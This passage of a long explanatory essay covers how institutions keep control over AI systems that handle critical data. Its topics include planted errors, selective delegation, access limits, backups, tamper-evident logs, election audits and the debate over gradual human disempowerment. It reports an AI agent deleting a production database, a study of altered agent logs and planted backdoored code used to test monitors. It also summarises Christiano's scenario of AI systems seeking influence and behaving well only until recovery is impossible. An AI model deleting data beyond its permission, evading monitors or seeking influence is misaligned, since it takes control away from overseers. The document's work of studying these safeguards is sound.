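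Explanations might also make decisions fairer without making them more accurate. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans with no special expertise to grant or deny parole. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was. The researchers measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, regardless of which group they judged more accurately. The average gap was 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 17 with the recommendation and 11 with the chart as well. The gap between male and female candidates fell from 24 points to 17 and then 11.

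However, each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart, and fewer decisions produce larger gaps by chance. Someone with no bias who judged 60% of cases correctly, about the average here, would typically show a gap of 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Most of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the different numbers of decisions. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter, but their results are very close to what chance would produce.

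The chart did not significantly change overall accuracy or how often people agreed with the AI, and it lowered the usability rating from 73 to 65 out of 100. The study used recommendations that were right exactly half the time and charts filled with random numbers, so a chart based on a real system might have different effects.

### Planting known errors

Airports have long used fake threats to test baggage screeners. A threat image projection system inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and when the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Many countries require these tests. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

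Planted errors let an institution calculate the share of errors its reviewers catch, because it knows where each one is. It can't do this with real errors, since it never hears about those that everybody missed. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. Suppose an officer reviews 40 claims a day from a system that is wrong 0.5% of the time. She will see one error a week on average. If the agency adds two claims with planted errors each day, she will have 5% more claims to read, and about 5% of all the claims she reads will contain an error.

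The first use is better established than the second. The paper on probe trials describes a benefit for finding rare targets, but notes that airports have mainly used planted threats to train and monitor staff. Planted threats can also be too easy to recognise. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some contain visual flaws or show unrealistic situations, which could make the system less effective.

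An agency's results will depend heavily on which errors it plants. The reviewers in Beck's experiment were much better at catching confused digits than errors that required understanding the rules, so an agency that planted only confused digits would greatly overestimate its officers' ability to catch errors. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend starting from a specific error that the organisation must be able to detect. False alarms also matter, because an officer who rejects every file will catch every planted error. In one of Gan and Gan's calculations, detection rises from 21.5% to 50.6% when reviewers are allowed to flag 20% of correct work instead of 5%, even though their skill is unchanged.

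If the agency plants errors only in files that reach an officer, it will learn nothing about the files that don't. At leading AI companies, less than 0.01% of what AI agents do reaches dedicated human safety review, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). The paper proposes planting flaws, such as code with a hidden way in, across all of the agents' work and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

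Planted errors can do harm if people miss them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests using a separate test environment to avoid this, and says that in some workplaces the risk is always too high. A benefits agency would have to intercept any planted refusal before it reached a claimant or entered the permanent record. Even then, a high catch rate would show only that officers notice errors, because an officer who is praised for catching a planted error may still get into trouble for overruling a real score.

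### Rotating, doubling and holding reviewers responsible

If one officer catches 20% of a system's errors, two officers who each review every claim independently will catch 36%, at twice the cost. They will catch fewer if they tend to miss the same errors, which is likely when both start from the same score and summary. The second officer should therefore work from the original documents without seeing the score or her colleague's decision. Letting the two confer has mixed effects. Daish and colleagues cite research in which groups made more accurate and less biased decisions than individuals, but also note that a group's desire to agree can override its judgement.

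Rotating reviewers is meant to keep them from getting too used to a system. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends moving reviews between teams, naming a weekly "AI skeptic" and occasionally bringing in outside experts. The article cites no test of these ideas. Rotation could also make reviews worse, because a reviewer may need months with a system to learn where it tends to fail.

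The evidence so far is discouraging on whether making reviewers answerable for outcomes leads them to check more. Kupfer and colleagues stressed to some participants that they were responsible for the choice of candidate, and this had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked. Telling people that the system could make errors did increase checking. However, the experiment did not test real penalties, and a threat to someone's job is much stronger than a reminder.

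Real penalties would have a different problem, because officers can be penalized only for errors that someone finds. If auditors look for overpayments and few refused claimants appeal, an officer who wants to avoid penalties will refuse more claims. Planted errors would give a fairer measure if they included both wrong refusals and wrong payments.

### Choosing which cases people decide

Thorough review of every case can take more time than the AI saves. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the example of an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes, which a person then spends 11 hours verifying. Selective delegation avoids this by letting the AI decide some cases alone and sending the rest to people.

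The AI's confidence can determine which cases are automated and which go to a human reviewer. Institutions often show confidence scores to reviewers, and *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study in which this helped people calibrate their trust. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out when it is better to use the score to automate the case instead. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the earlier experiment with radiologists.

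Their method is for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true. The AI estimates the probability *x* that it is true. The estimates must be calibrated, so that of all the statements rated 80% likely, 80% are true. An AI that decides alone picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. *V*(*x*) is the probability that a person who sees the estimate answers correctly. The best policy compares the two:

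ask a person if *V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*); otherwise automate.

Designers can estimate *V* by showing people the AI's estimates and recording how often they answer correctly. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or on how the AI chose which cases to send them. If that holds, designers can use one experiment to predict the results of arrangements that nobody has tried.

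In the first experiment, 1,501 US adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, with estimates from GPT-4o. They could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct answer. When the AI's estimate was 57%, people were right about 64% of the time, so asking them was worthwhile. When it was 81%, they were right about 79% of the time and would have done better to copy the AI. People were more accurate than the AI only when its estimate was between 33% and 69%.

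A second experiment tested the predictions on 2,000 other people, who judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The times below are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, seeing the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, seeing one of three broad estimates | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
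| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Selective delegation was only 1.6 points more accurate than full automation and 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide every case with AI help, but it took 55% less human time than having people decide every case. Showing people the AI's estimate in delegated cases made almost no difference, because the estimate contains little information when the AI is unsure.

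A rational person would never do worse than the AI, because she could always copy its answer. But these participants often wrongly overruled the AI, so the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident. Agarwal and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely true, 16% were false. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting participants' distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. The radiologists in the earlier experiment had the opposite problem, so an agency would need to measure *V* for its own officers. Better training might also justify giving them more cases.

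The amount of work left to people also depends on the AI. Agarwal and colleagues predict that the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, a leading model in mid-2026, would send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. That policy would be only 0.4 points more accurate than full automation. But accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

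### The cases nobody reads

The most accurate way to divide work between people and AI can leave people with little control. Suppose Harker's agency receives 1,000 claims a day, and its system decides 860 and sends officers the 140 it is least sure about. If 3% of the automated decisions are wrong, about 26 claimants a day get a wrong decision that even careful officers can't catch, because they never see it.

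The 140 claims are also a poor guide to the system's overall accuracy. Officers see only the claims it is unsure about, so they may think it much worse than it is. They also can't tell whether it is still right about the claims it decides alone. If an update made the system confidently misread hospital letters, the affected claims would never reach them. Harker's claim could be one of these, because a system that had lost the words "on a good day" might confidently find her ineligible.

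Officers would get less practice with ordinary claims, too. Gan and Gan modelled organisations that keep only as much human skill as seems worth paying for. With the best automated checker, the organisation detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails. With the weakest checker, it detects 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. These numbers come from a model, not real organisations, but they show how a seemingly sensible saving on human skill could leave nobody able to take over when the checker fails.

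The method for selective delegation doesn't account for any of this by itself, because it judges each case by whether the answer is right. The ability to notice a future failure doesn't make today's answer to any claim more accurate, so an agency has to require that ability separately.

Fully reviewing a random sample of the automated claims would partly fix the problem. Each day, the agency could draw 20 of the 860 and mix them, unmarked, with the 140 that officers already receive. An officer would read the original documents and decide before seeing the system's answer. At half an hour each, the 20 claims would take ten hours of work a day.

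Because these claims are selected at random, the sample can include errors the system made with high confidence. If 3% of automated decisions are wrong, officers should find about three errors a week. If an update raised the rate to 20%, they would find about four a day, and the agency could then automate fewer claims or switch the system off. Agarwal and colleagues point out that designers can recalibrate an AI's estimates from a sample of cases with known answers, which these reviews could supply. Officers would also keep seeing ordinary claims.

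The officer's answer shouldn't automatically replace the system's, since people in the fact-checking experiment did worse than the AI on cases where the AI was confident. A second officer could settle disagreements. The sample will also be slow to reveal rare errors, and the agency will need more claims to detect smaller problems.

The sample helps future claimants more than those whose claims the system has already decided. If the system had refused Harker's claim with high confidence, there would have been about a 2% chance of an officer reading her file that day. Otherwise, she would have had to appeal.

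## How can people check and undo what a data system does?

An agency that reviews 20 automated claims a day still lets hundreds of others through unread. It needs limits on what the system can do with those claims, and ways to find and reverse the system's mistakes. These safeguards can work even if nobody is watching when a mistake happens.

### Narrow access and second approvals

Narrow access rights help people keep control over who or what can access and write data. A program with read-only access to claims can't change them, even if it badly misinterprets its task. Railway, which hosted the PocketOS database, lets customers limit a token to one project or to one environment within it, as Abdelwahab explains. If the PocketOS token had covered only the staging environment, the agent's deletion request would probably have failed.

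Access rights can also expire. A token that works for an hour is useless to an agent that finds it in an old file a month later. Railway's newer connection for AI tools issues short-lived tokens and prompts the user to choose which projects they cover.

A permission can be narrow enough to cover a single action, which protects people's control over what a system does. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. Under the firm's policy, a person must first approve a permission that names the recipient and contains a digital fingerprint of the attachment. If the mail system enforced that policy, the agent could send only the approved file, and only to the named recipient. The person could still approve the wrong file without realising what was in it.

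Two-person approval protects control over writing and acting by requiring a second person to authorise a change. The US standards agency NIST includes it in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction* reproduces the control for backups, which requires two qualified people to carry out any deletion. It also advises organisations to consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

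Evidence from hospitals suggests that a second person often adds little scrutiny. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses checked drugs in pairs. They could still have stopped 29 errors at the time of the check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step together and failed to recognise the mistake. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies in that review had not established whether the two checks were independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out that a signature doesn't establish whether checks were independent either.

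Two-person approval also prevents an agent with one engineer's credentials from deleting anything by itself, provided the agent can't use the other engineer's credentials too. This protection doesn't depend on how carefully the second engineer reads the request. The rule causes delay, so it suits permanent deletions better than urgent repairs.

### Delayed deletion and separate backups

With delayed deletion, the system hides deleted data but keeps it for a set period so that people can still restore it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* that a delay helps only if an alert reaches someone in time. If an agent deletes a database at six on Friday evening, a 48-hour delay will run out before anyone returns to work on Monday.

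The delay also covers only the kinds of deletion its designers anticipated. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer, docrocket-mad, had erased data with a command inside the database instead of deleting the volume that held it. A reply in the support thread said Railway could do nothing without a separate backup. If an agent overwrites 4,000 account balances with wrong figures, the delay may not apply because nothing has been deleted.

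Backups can reverse all of these mistakes if the system that made the mistakes can't access the copies. NCSC recommends that backup services refuse destructive requests from every customer account, whether a person or a program uses it. Customers would confirm any exceptional deletion through a separate channel agreed in advance. NCSC also recommends keeping backups for a fixed time instead of keeping a fixed number. If a company keeps only its latest 24 copies and a faulty program saves a corrupted one every hour, the last good copy will be gone within a day.

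An organisation needs a separate backup even if it keeps several copies of its data under one account. In May 2024 the Australian pension fund UniSuper, which had about 647,000 members, lost a large part of its computer systems on Google Cloud. Google staff had left one field blank when they set up the service in 2023. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), the software therefore gave the service a one-year term and deleted it when the year ended. UniSuper received no warning because it had not requested the deletion.

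UniSuper had duplicated its systems in two locations, but the deletion removed both copies. In a joint statement with Google, UniSuper (2024) said backups with another provider had limited the data loss and sped up recovery. Google later said there were also backups in a separate Google storage service, which the deletion had not affected. Restoring everything still took several days of continuous work.

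None of these safeguards protects people's control over how data is interpreted. A system that can't delete anything can still give Denise Harker's disability claim 42 points when it deserves 60, and every backup will then contain the wrong score.

### How a chained log reveals tampering

To correct a decision, people need to know what the system did and whether anyone has changed the record since. A tamper-evident log uses a hash to reveal later changes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from text. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. Finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible.

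Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. The table shows part of Harker's file, with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System scores the claim at 42 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Officer refuses the claim | 7c1e | b09d |
| 3 | Agency sends the refusal | b09d | 41fa |

Suppose that Harker appeals, and someone at the agency changes the 42 to 32 to make the refusal look safer.

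1. An auditor recalculates the hash of entry 1 and gets e35a instead of 7c1e, which reveals the change.
2. If the person also replaces the hash stored with entry 1, entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so the two no longer match.
3. Correcting entry 2 changes its own hash, which breaks the link to entry 3.
4. If the person rewrites all three entries, the links match again, but the last hash is no longer 41fa. Anyone who kept a copy of 41fa can tell that the log has changed.

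*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test in which software detected all 500 attempts to tamper with a chained log, including edits, deletions and reordered entries. But the log used a secret key that the simulated attackers didn't have. An administrator who controls both the log and its verification can recalculate the whole chain or cut off the last few entries. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that a shortened chain still passes verification, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain.

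Someone outside the organisation therefore has to hold the latest hash and the number of entries. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) proposed ways to prevent backdating even if the time-stamping service colluded with its customer. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used their ideas since 1995 and has published its current hash in the *New York Times*. A forger would have to alter every printed copy to hide a change.

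Many logs also carry digital signatures, and some of these may need replacing. Gongora reports in *Digital security* that AI companies have privately disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptographic systems. The chief executive of the security company Cloudflare advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. Many signatures use these methods, though a plain hash chain uses neither. British officials agreed with their US counterparts that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

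### Was the entry true when the system wrote it?

A hash chain shows that an entry hasn't changed, but the entry may have been false from the start. Horizon recorded a single cash delivery four times, and a hash chain would have preserved all four records.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made an AI agent's harness, which usually writes the log, leave out the AI model's reply in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The log's hash chain passed verification in all 28. Logs can also be incomplete when nobody has interfered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left out some of the model's requests in 19 of 28 runs.

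Comparing the log with a separately kept record worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept their own ledger of the messages between model and harness. A mismatch showed either that a message was missing from the harness's log or that the log contained an invented one. On one set of runs, with all the rules fixed in advance, this comparison detected 64 of 66 altered logs and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered ones.

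A second record is especially important for checking claims that something always happens. Zhao points out that one properly documented exception can disprove the claim that a person approves every external email. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that no email is missing from the record, which the agent's own log can't provide. The mail system's log could, if every outgoing email has to pass through that system. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but according to Zhao it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

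### Software independence in elections

Some touchscreen voting machines kept only an electronic record of each vote, so if the software recorded a vote for the wrong candidate, there was no other record to check it against. *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposed that voting systems should be software-independent, meaning that an undetected software fault can't cause an undetectable change in the result.

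The software may still have faults, but those faults must leave evidence outside the software. Paper ballots can provide this evidence because voters can read them and officials can count them by hand. Rivest and Wack call a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the result without holding the election again. This corresponds to the ability to restore data. If a paper trail can reveal an error but doesn't legally count as a ballot, the system meets only the weaker standard of software independence.

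They rejected a proposal to replace paper with a second electronic system from a different vendor, because both records would depend on software. By that standard, the ledger in *Hearsay* makes an audit independent of the harness, but the audit still depends on other software.

The US guidelines for voting systems adopted the principle in 2021. But *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) argues that the principle alone doesn't justify trust in a result. A verifiable election may never be verified if the necessary checks are too expensive or the law doesn't require them. The paper also cites considerable evidence that voters rarely check paper printed by a machine. If the machine prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, a later hand count will count the vote for the wrong candidate. Ballots that voters mark by hand avoid this problem, but *Public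 Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) stresses that officials still have to keep them complete and intact.

### Risk-limiting audits

In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong result stand.

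Suppose the machines report that Ahmed beat Brown with 60% of the vote, and the risk limit is 5%. One common method starts with the number 1. Each sampled ballot for Ahmed multiplies it by 1.2 (60% divided by 50%), and each ballot for Brown multiplies it by 0.8 (40% divided by 50%). Officials confirm the result if the number reaches 20. If Ahmed had really tied or lost, the number would not tend to grow, and it would have at most a 1 in 20 chance, or 5%, of ever reaching 20.

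If Ahmed really won 60% of the vote, the officials will need about 150 ballots on average. At 52%, they will need about 3,800, because a small lead is harder to distinguish from a tie. The total number of voters makes little difference.

This method is efficient partly because an election has one result that applies to everyone, whereas a benefits agency produces a separate result for each claimant. A random sample of claims can show that the agency's system often misreads hospital letters, but Harker will benefit only if the agency then looks for the other claims with the same error.

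### Independent records outside elections

Rivest and Wack's standard can apply to other critical data. An agency could require that an unnoticed error in its AI system never cause an undetectable change in a decision. It would then need a record that the system can't alter, preferably one that someone else holds.

| Record | Independent record | What may remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | Other banks' records of transfers | Whether the customer authorised them |
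| AI summary of a hospital letter | The hospital's original letter | Whether the doctor was right |
| AI-drafted police report | The body-camera recording | What happened outside the picture |
| Cash in a shop's accounts | A physical count and delivery receipts | Who took any missing money |
| Prediction that a claimant will commit fraud | None when the system makes it | Whether the prediction is right |

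Two banks' records are electronic, so they don't fully meet Rivest and Wack's standard. They are still useful because the banks have different interests and usually different software. If both banks used the same software supplier, one fault could affect both records.

The agency could also send each claimant the system's summary before deciding the claim. Harker would probably notice that "on a good day" was missing. Other claimants may be too ill to check, or may not understand what the summary leaves out, so the agency couldn't assume a summary was accurate because the claimant didn't object.

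Predictions are harder to audit because no one can check them against the right answer when they are made. The agency could later compare fraud scores with what claimants did, but if it refused everyone with a high score, it would never learn which of them would have been honest. Experts can check Harker's score of 42 against her medical evidence, but they may disagree about how severe her injury is.

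### How many records to check

Where an independent record exists, the agency can work out how many files to compare with it. Let *e* be the share of files with an error and *c* the checker's catch rate. If the checker draws *n* files at random from a very large set, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e* × *c*)^*n*.

If 1% of files are wrong and the checker notices every error, a sample of 299 files gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the checker notices only 20% of errors, the chance of finding an error in any one file falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the checker needs 1,497 files for the same 95% chance. At half an hour per file and 20 files a day, the work increases from about 150 hours over 15 working days to about 750 hours over 75 working days.

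An agency could easily misread a sample with no reported errors if it ignored how many errors its checker misses. Finding no errors in 299 files is good evidence that fewer than 1% of all files are wrong, provided the checker catches every wrong file. If the checker catches only 20% of them, the same result is equally good evidence only that fewer than about 5% are wrong. This checker would find nothing in 299 files 55% of the time if 1% of all files were wrong.

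The agency could estimate the catch rate by planting errors, but the average can mislead. The figure of 1,497 assumes that the checker has a 20% chance of noticing each error. If she catches every confused digit but never notices a missing qualification, no sample, however large, will reveal the missing qualifications. To find those, she has to compare the summary with the original letter and know what to look for.

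Finding rare errors takes many checks. If one file in 10,000 is wrong, even a perfect checker needs to read about 30,000 files to have a 95% chance of finding an error. The agency can reduce the work if it knows where errors are likely. Suppose 1% of the files in a set are wrong, and all the errors are in handwritten letters, which make up 5% of the files. Then 20% of the letters are wrong, and a perfect checker needs to read only 14 of them for the same 95% chance.

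### Delays, administrators and AI auditors

Some of these safeguards conflict with other duties. A hospital that publishes patients' records by mistake can't wait 48 hours to remove them. It could take them offline at once and delay only the permanent deletion, but a backup will still contain data the hospital may be legally required to erase. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that partly resolves this conflict by storing personal details separately from the hashes, so an organisation can erase the details without breaking the chain.

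Someone can usually override the rules. An administrator may be able to widen a token's permissions, shorten the deletion delay or give an agent both approvals. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that when an organisation runs its own tamper-evident log, outsiders still have to trust that organisation. This matters most when the organisation is a party to the dispute, as the Post Office was. Giving another institution the backups or the latest hash reduces the danger, but people then have to trust that institution to keep them safe and produce them when asked.

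Agencies may also use AI for auditing, since it can read every file while people read a few hundred. Dai and colleagues tested three AI models on 115 altered logs and their originals, without giving them the second record. One model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another detected 85% but flagged 42% of the originals, so many of its warnings were false. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, did worse than the first model, detecting 37% of the alterations and wrongly flagging 10% of the originals.

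The AI models also overestimated their evidence. The share of citations they called corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share with support beyond the agent's own words. Giving them the second record barely helped them identify the original fault in the code. The comparison that caught 64 of 66 altered logs used fixed rules rather than a model's judgement.

An AI auditor may also make the same mistakes as the system it checks, so the agency would still need people to check a random sample of the files the auditor passed against the original letters.

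## Can people keep control in the long run if AI keeps improving?

An institution has to keep paying for random checks, separate backups and fair appeals even after years in which its AI system has made few mistakes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions will come under growing pressure to stop paying. The title refers to a slow and possibly permanent loss of human influence as the economy, culture and the state come to need people less. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or deceiving anyone, even if each did exactly what its owner asked.

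### The argument in six premises

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in almost all of these roles.
3. Competition punishes the companies and countries that keep people in place.
4. People lose bargaining power because institutions need them less, and lose skills because they no longer do the work.
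5. The economy, culture and the state reinforce one another's drift, so people can't count on one of them to correct the others.
6. The loss becomes hard or impossible to reverse.

The first premise is the least familiar. Kulveit and colleagues say that people influence institutions explicitly, through actions such as voting, striking and boycotting, and implicitly, because institutions can't function without them. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens educated and healthy whoever wins the election. Police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. No state has ever run without people, so it is hard to tell how much of states' good behaviour depends on needing them.

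People's share of the decisions might shrink while their living standards hold up or improve, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a loss of influence is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it.

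### Christiano's earlier version

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar future in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first half of the essay, AI makes institutions much better at improving whatever they can measure, and the measures slowly stop reflecting what people wanted. A police force that aims to reduce complaints might end up suppressing them. A benefits agency that counts appeals as errors could do something similar if its system learned which wording in a refusal letter discourages people from appealing. The agency would record fewer errors because claimants had lost their means of correcting it.

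In the second half, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well only until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. Christiano also imagined a quieter ending in which leaders find that they control a bureaucracy or an army in name only. In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he said people would eventually be unable to roll back the changes because almost everyone "doing anything in the world", by which he mostly meant AI systems, would not want the changes rolled back.

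Christiano described what might happen if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their users want. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that people could lose their influence even if researchers solve it.

### A tax authority that depends on AI

Suppose a tax authority makes businesses report every invoice as they issue it, and promises to pay refunds within a day. It receives 10 million invoices a day. An officer can check 100 a day, so the authority's 4,000 officers can check 4% of them, while its AI system checks them all. The authority then cuts the number of officers to 400.

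The officers used to protect taxpayers in ways outside their job description. They could question an absurd rule, talk to a newspaper or go on strike. The remaining 400 can check only 0.4% of invoices, and a strike by them would hardly interrupt tax collection.

A tax authority faces less direct competition than a company because taxpayers can't switch to a rival. Its pressure to automate comes from ministers who want savings and from fraudsters who can use AI to produce false invoices faster than officers can read them. Banks are more exposed to competition, because a customer who has to wait three days for a loan decision can go to a bank that answers in a minute. A law requiring every bank to have a person review its refusals would remove that disadvantage, at least among banks in the same country.

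The company that supplies the tax system might then use its profits to lobby for invoices in a format that only software can read. If most tax revenue came from a few AI companies, ministers would have less reason to care how the tax authority treated a plumber.

The tax authority would need 100,000 officers to check every invoice by hand, but it could still go back to working without AI if it asked for returns every three months and checked a sample of them. Parliament chose the speed that makes AI indispensable, and people keep some control as long as Parliament can choose a slower one without serious harm. A hospital has less freedom to slow down. If its AI system watches every patient's heart rate and breathing second by second, going back to nurses' rounds every four hours would mean discovering some emergencies too late.

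### Which premises have evidence?

| Premise | Evidence so far | What is still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | States that live on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens | Whether established democracies would change in the same way |
| AI is a cheaper, better substitute | AI is more accurate than most professionals at some tasks | That it will replace people in nearly all work |
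| Competition punishes keeping people | Software companies let AI agents act without approval to save time | That companies and countries with strong human checks will fail |
| People lose bargaining power and skill | Some learners learn less with AI, while results for experts are mixed | A loss of power or skill across society |
| Parts of society reinforce one another | Companies have long used their profits to influence laws and opinion | That these effects will overwhelm elections, courts and the press |
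| The loss is hard to reverse | Institutions struggle when systems they depend on fail | That no realistic way back will remain |

Oil states offer useful but limited evidence. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on "rentier states", whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens' taxes and consent. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that people build while they have bargaining power may therefore survive after they lose it, although Norway is an imperfect test because it still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to work.

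In the Horizon scandal, the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters with the help of a change in the law that it had argued for, a small example of one part of society weakening another. But the government has since paid compensation, and such corrections should become rarer if the argument is right.

Published estimates of how likely disempowerment is, or how fast it would happen, are based on judgement. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in human extinction. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models institutions that keep moving their experts from long-term work to the latest crisis, until too few remain to challenge AI systems' decisions. In the simulations, institutions pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years,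 or after 25 to 35 years with the usual safeguards. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from observing institutions.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but remained tools. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later that year, they argue that many steps separate a more capable model from its effects on society, and that people can intervene at each one. Someone has to turn the model into a product, users have to learn it, and organisations and laws have to adapt.

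These stages can take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also stress that people don't necessarily use a tool once it is available. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

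Other figures suggest slow change. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* reported in February 2026 that 80% of firms in a large survey had seen no effect of AI on their productivity or employment. Ethan Zuckerman writes in Prospect magazine that the Mayo Clinic, a leading US hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. He adds that it has 55% more radiologists than it did nine years earlier, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training them.

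Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows for AI to keep improving. They think the most important limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, in laws, professional codes and liability for mistakes, so a better model can't remove them by itself. They also expect people to stay in charge. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, summarises their prediction that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs.

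They also have good reason to distrust detailed forecasts. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of the following five years that proved remarkably accurate about AI's abilities. Its predictions about AI's effects on society were largely wrong, as he later conceded. The argument for gradual disempowerment consists mostly of predictions about AI's effects on society.

### How much does slow adoption help?

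Slow adoption gives people time to respond, but it doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment, which is slow by definition. The two sides disagree mainly about how institutions will use that time.

Adoption may also be speeding up in work that involves critical data. About half of the primary care doctors in the West Health-Gallup survey had used AI to review test results or imaging. That question was broader than the earlier one about second opinions on a diagnosis, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the later figure makes it harder to argue that doctors keep AI away from patients' records.

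The number of radiologists doesn't show who decides what a scan means. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. A radiologist who accepts nearly all of an AI's readings could report on twice as many scans as a colleague who reads each one herself. If the hospital rewards speed, the faster way of working will spread, and employment figures won't show the change.

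Some of the obstacles that slow AI down also keep people in control. In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor announced a research lab to study such bottlenecks. According to *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026), they want institutions to redesign slow processes such as clinical trials so that AI's benefits reach people sooner. Neely, a consultant, adds that some approval chains in organisations exist for good reason and others are only habit. The two are hard to tell apart, because an officer's review that hasn't changed a decision for a year looks like habit but may be the only thing that would catch a faulty update.

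Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near it. That judgement is less secure now that AI agents write a growing share of the code at the companies that develop them. However, they maintain that even self-improving AI would face the limits outside the technology.

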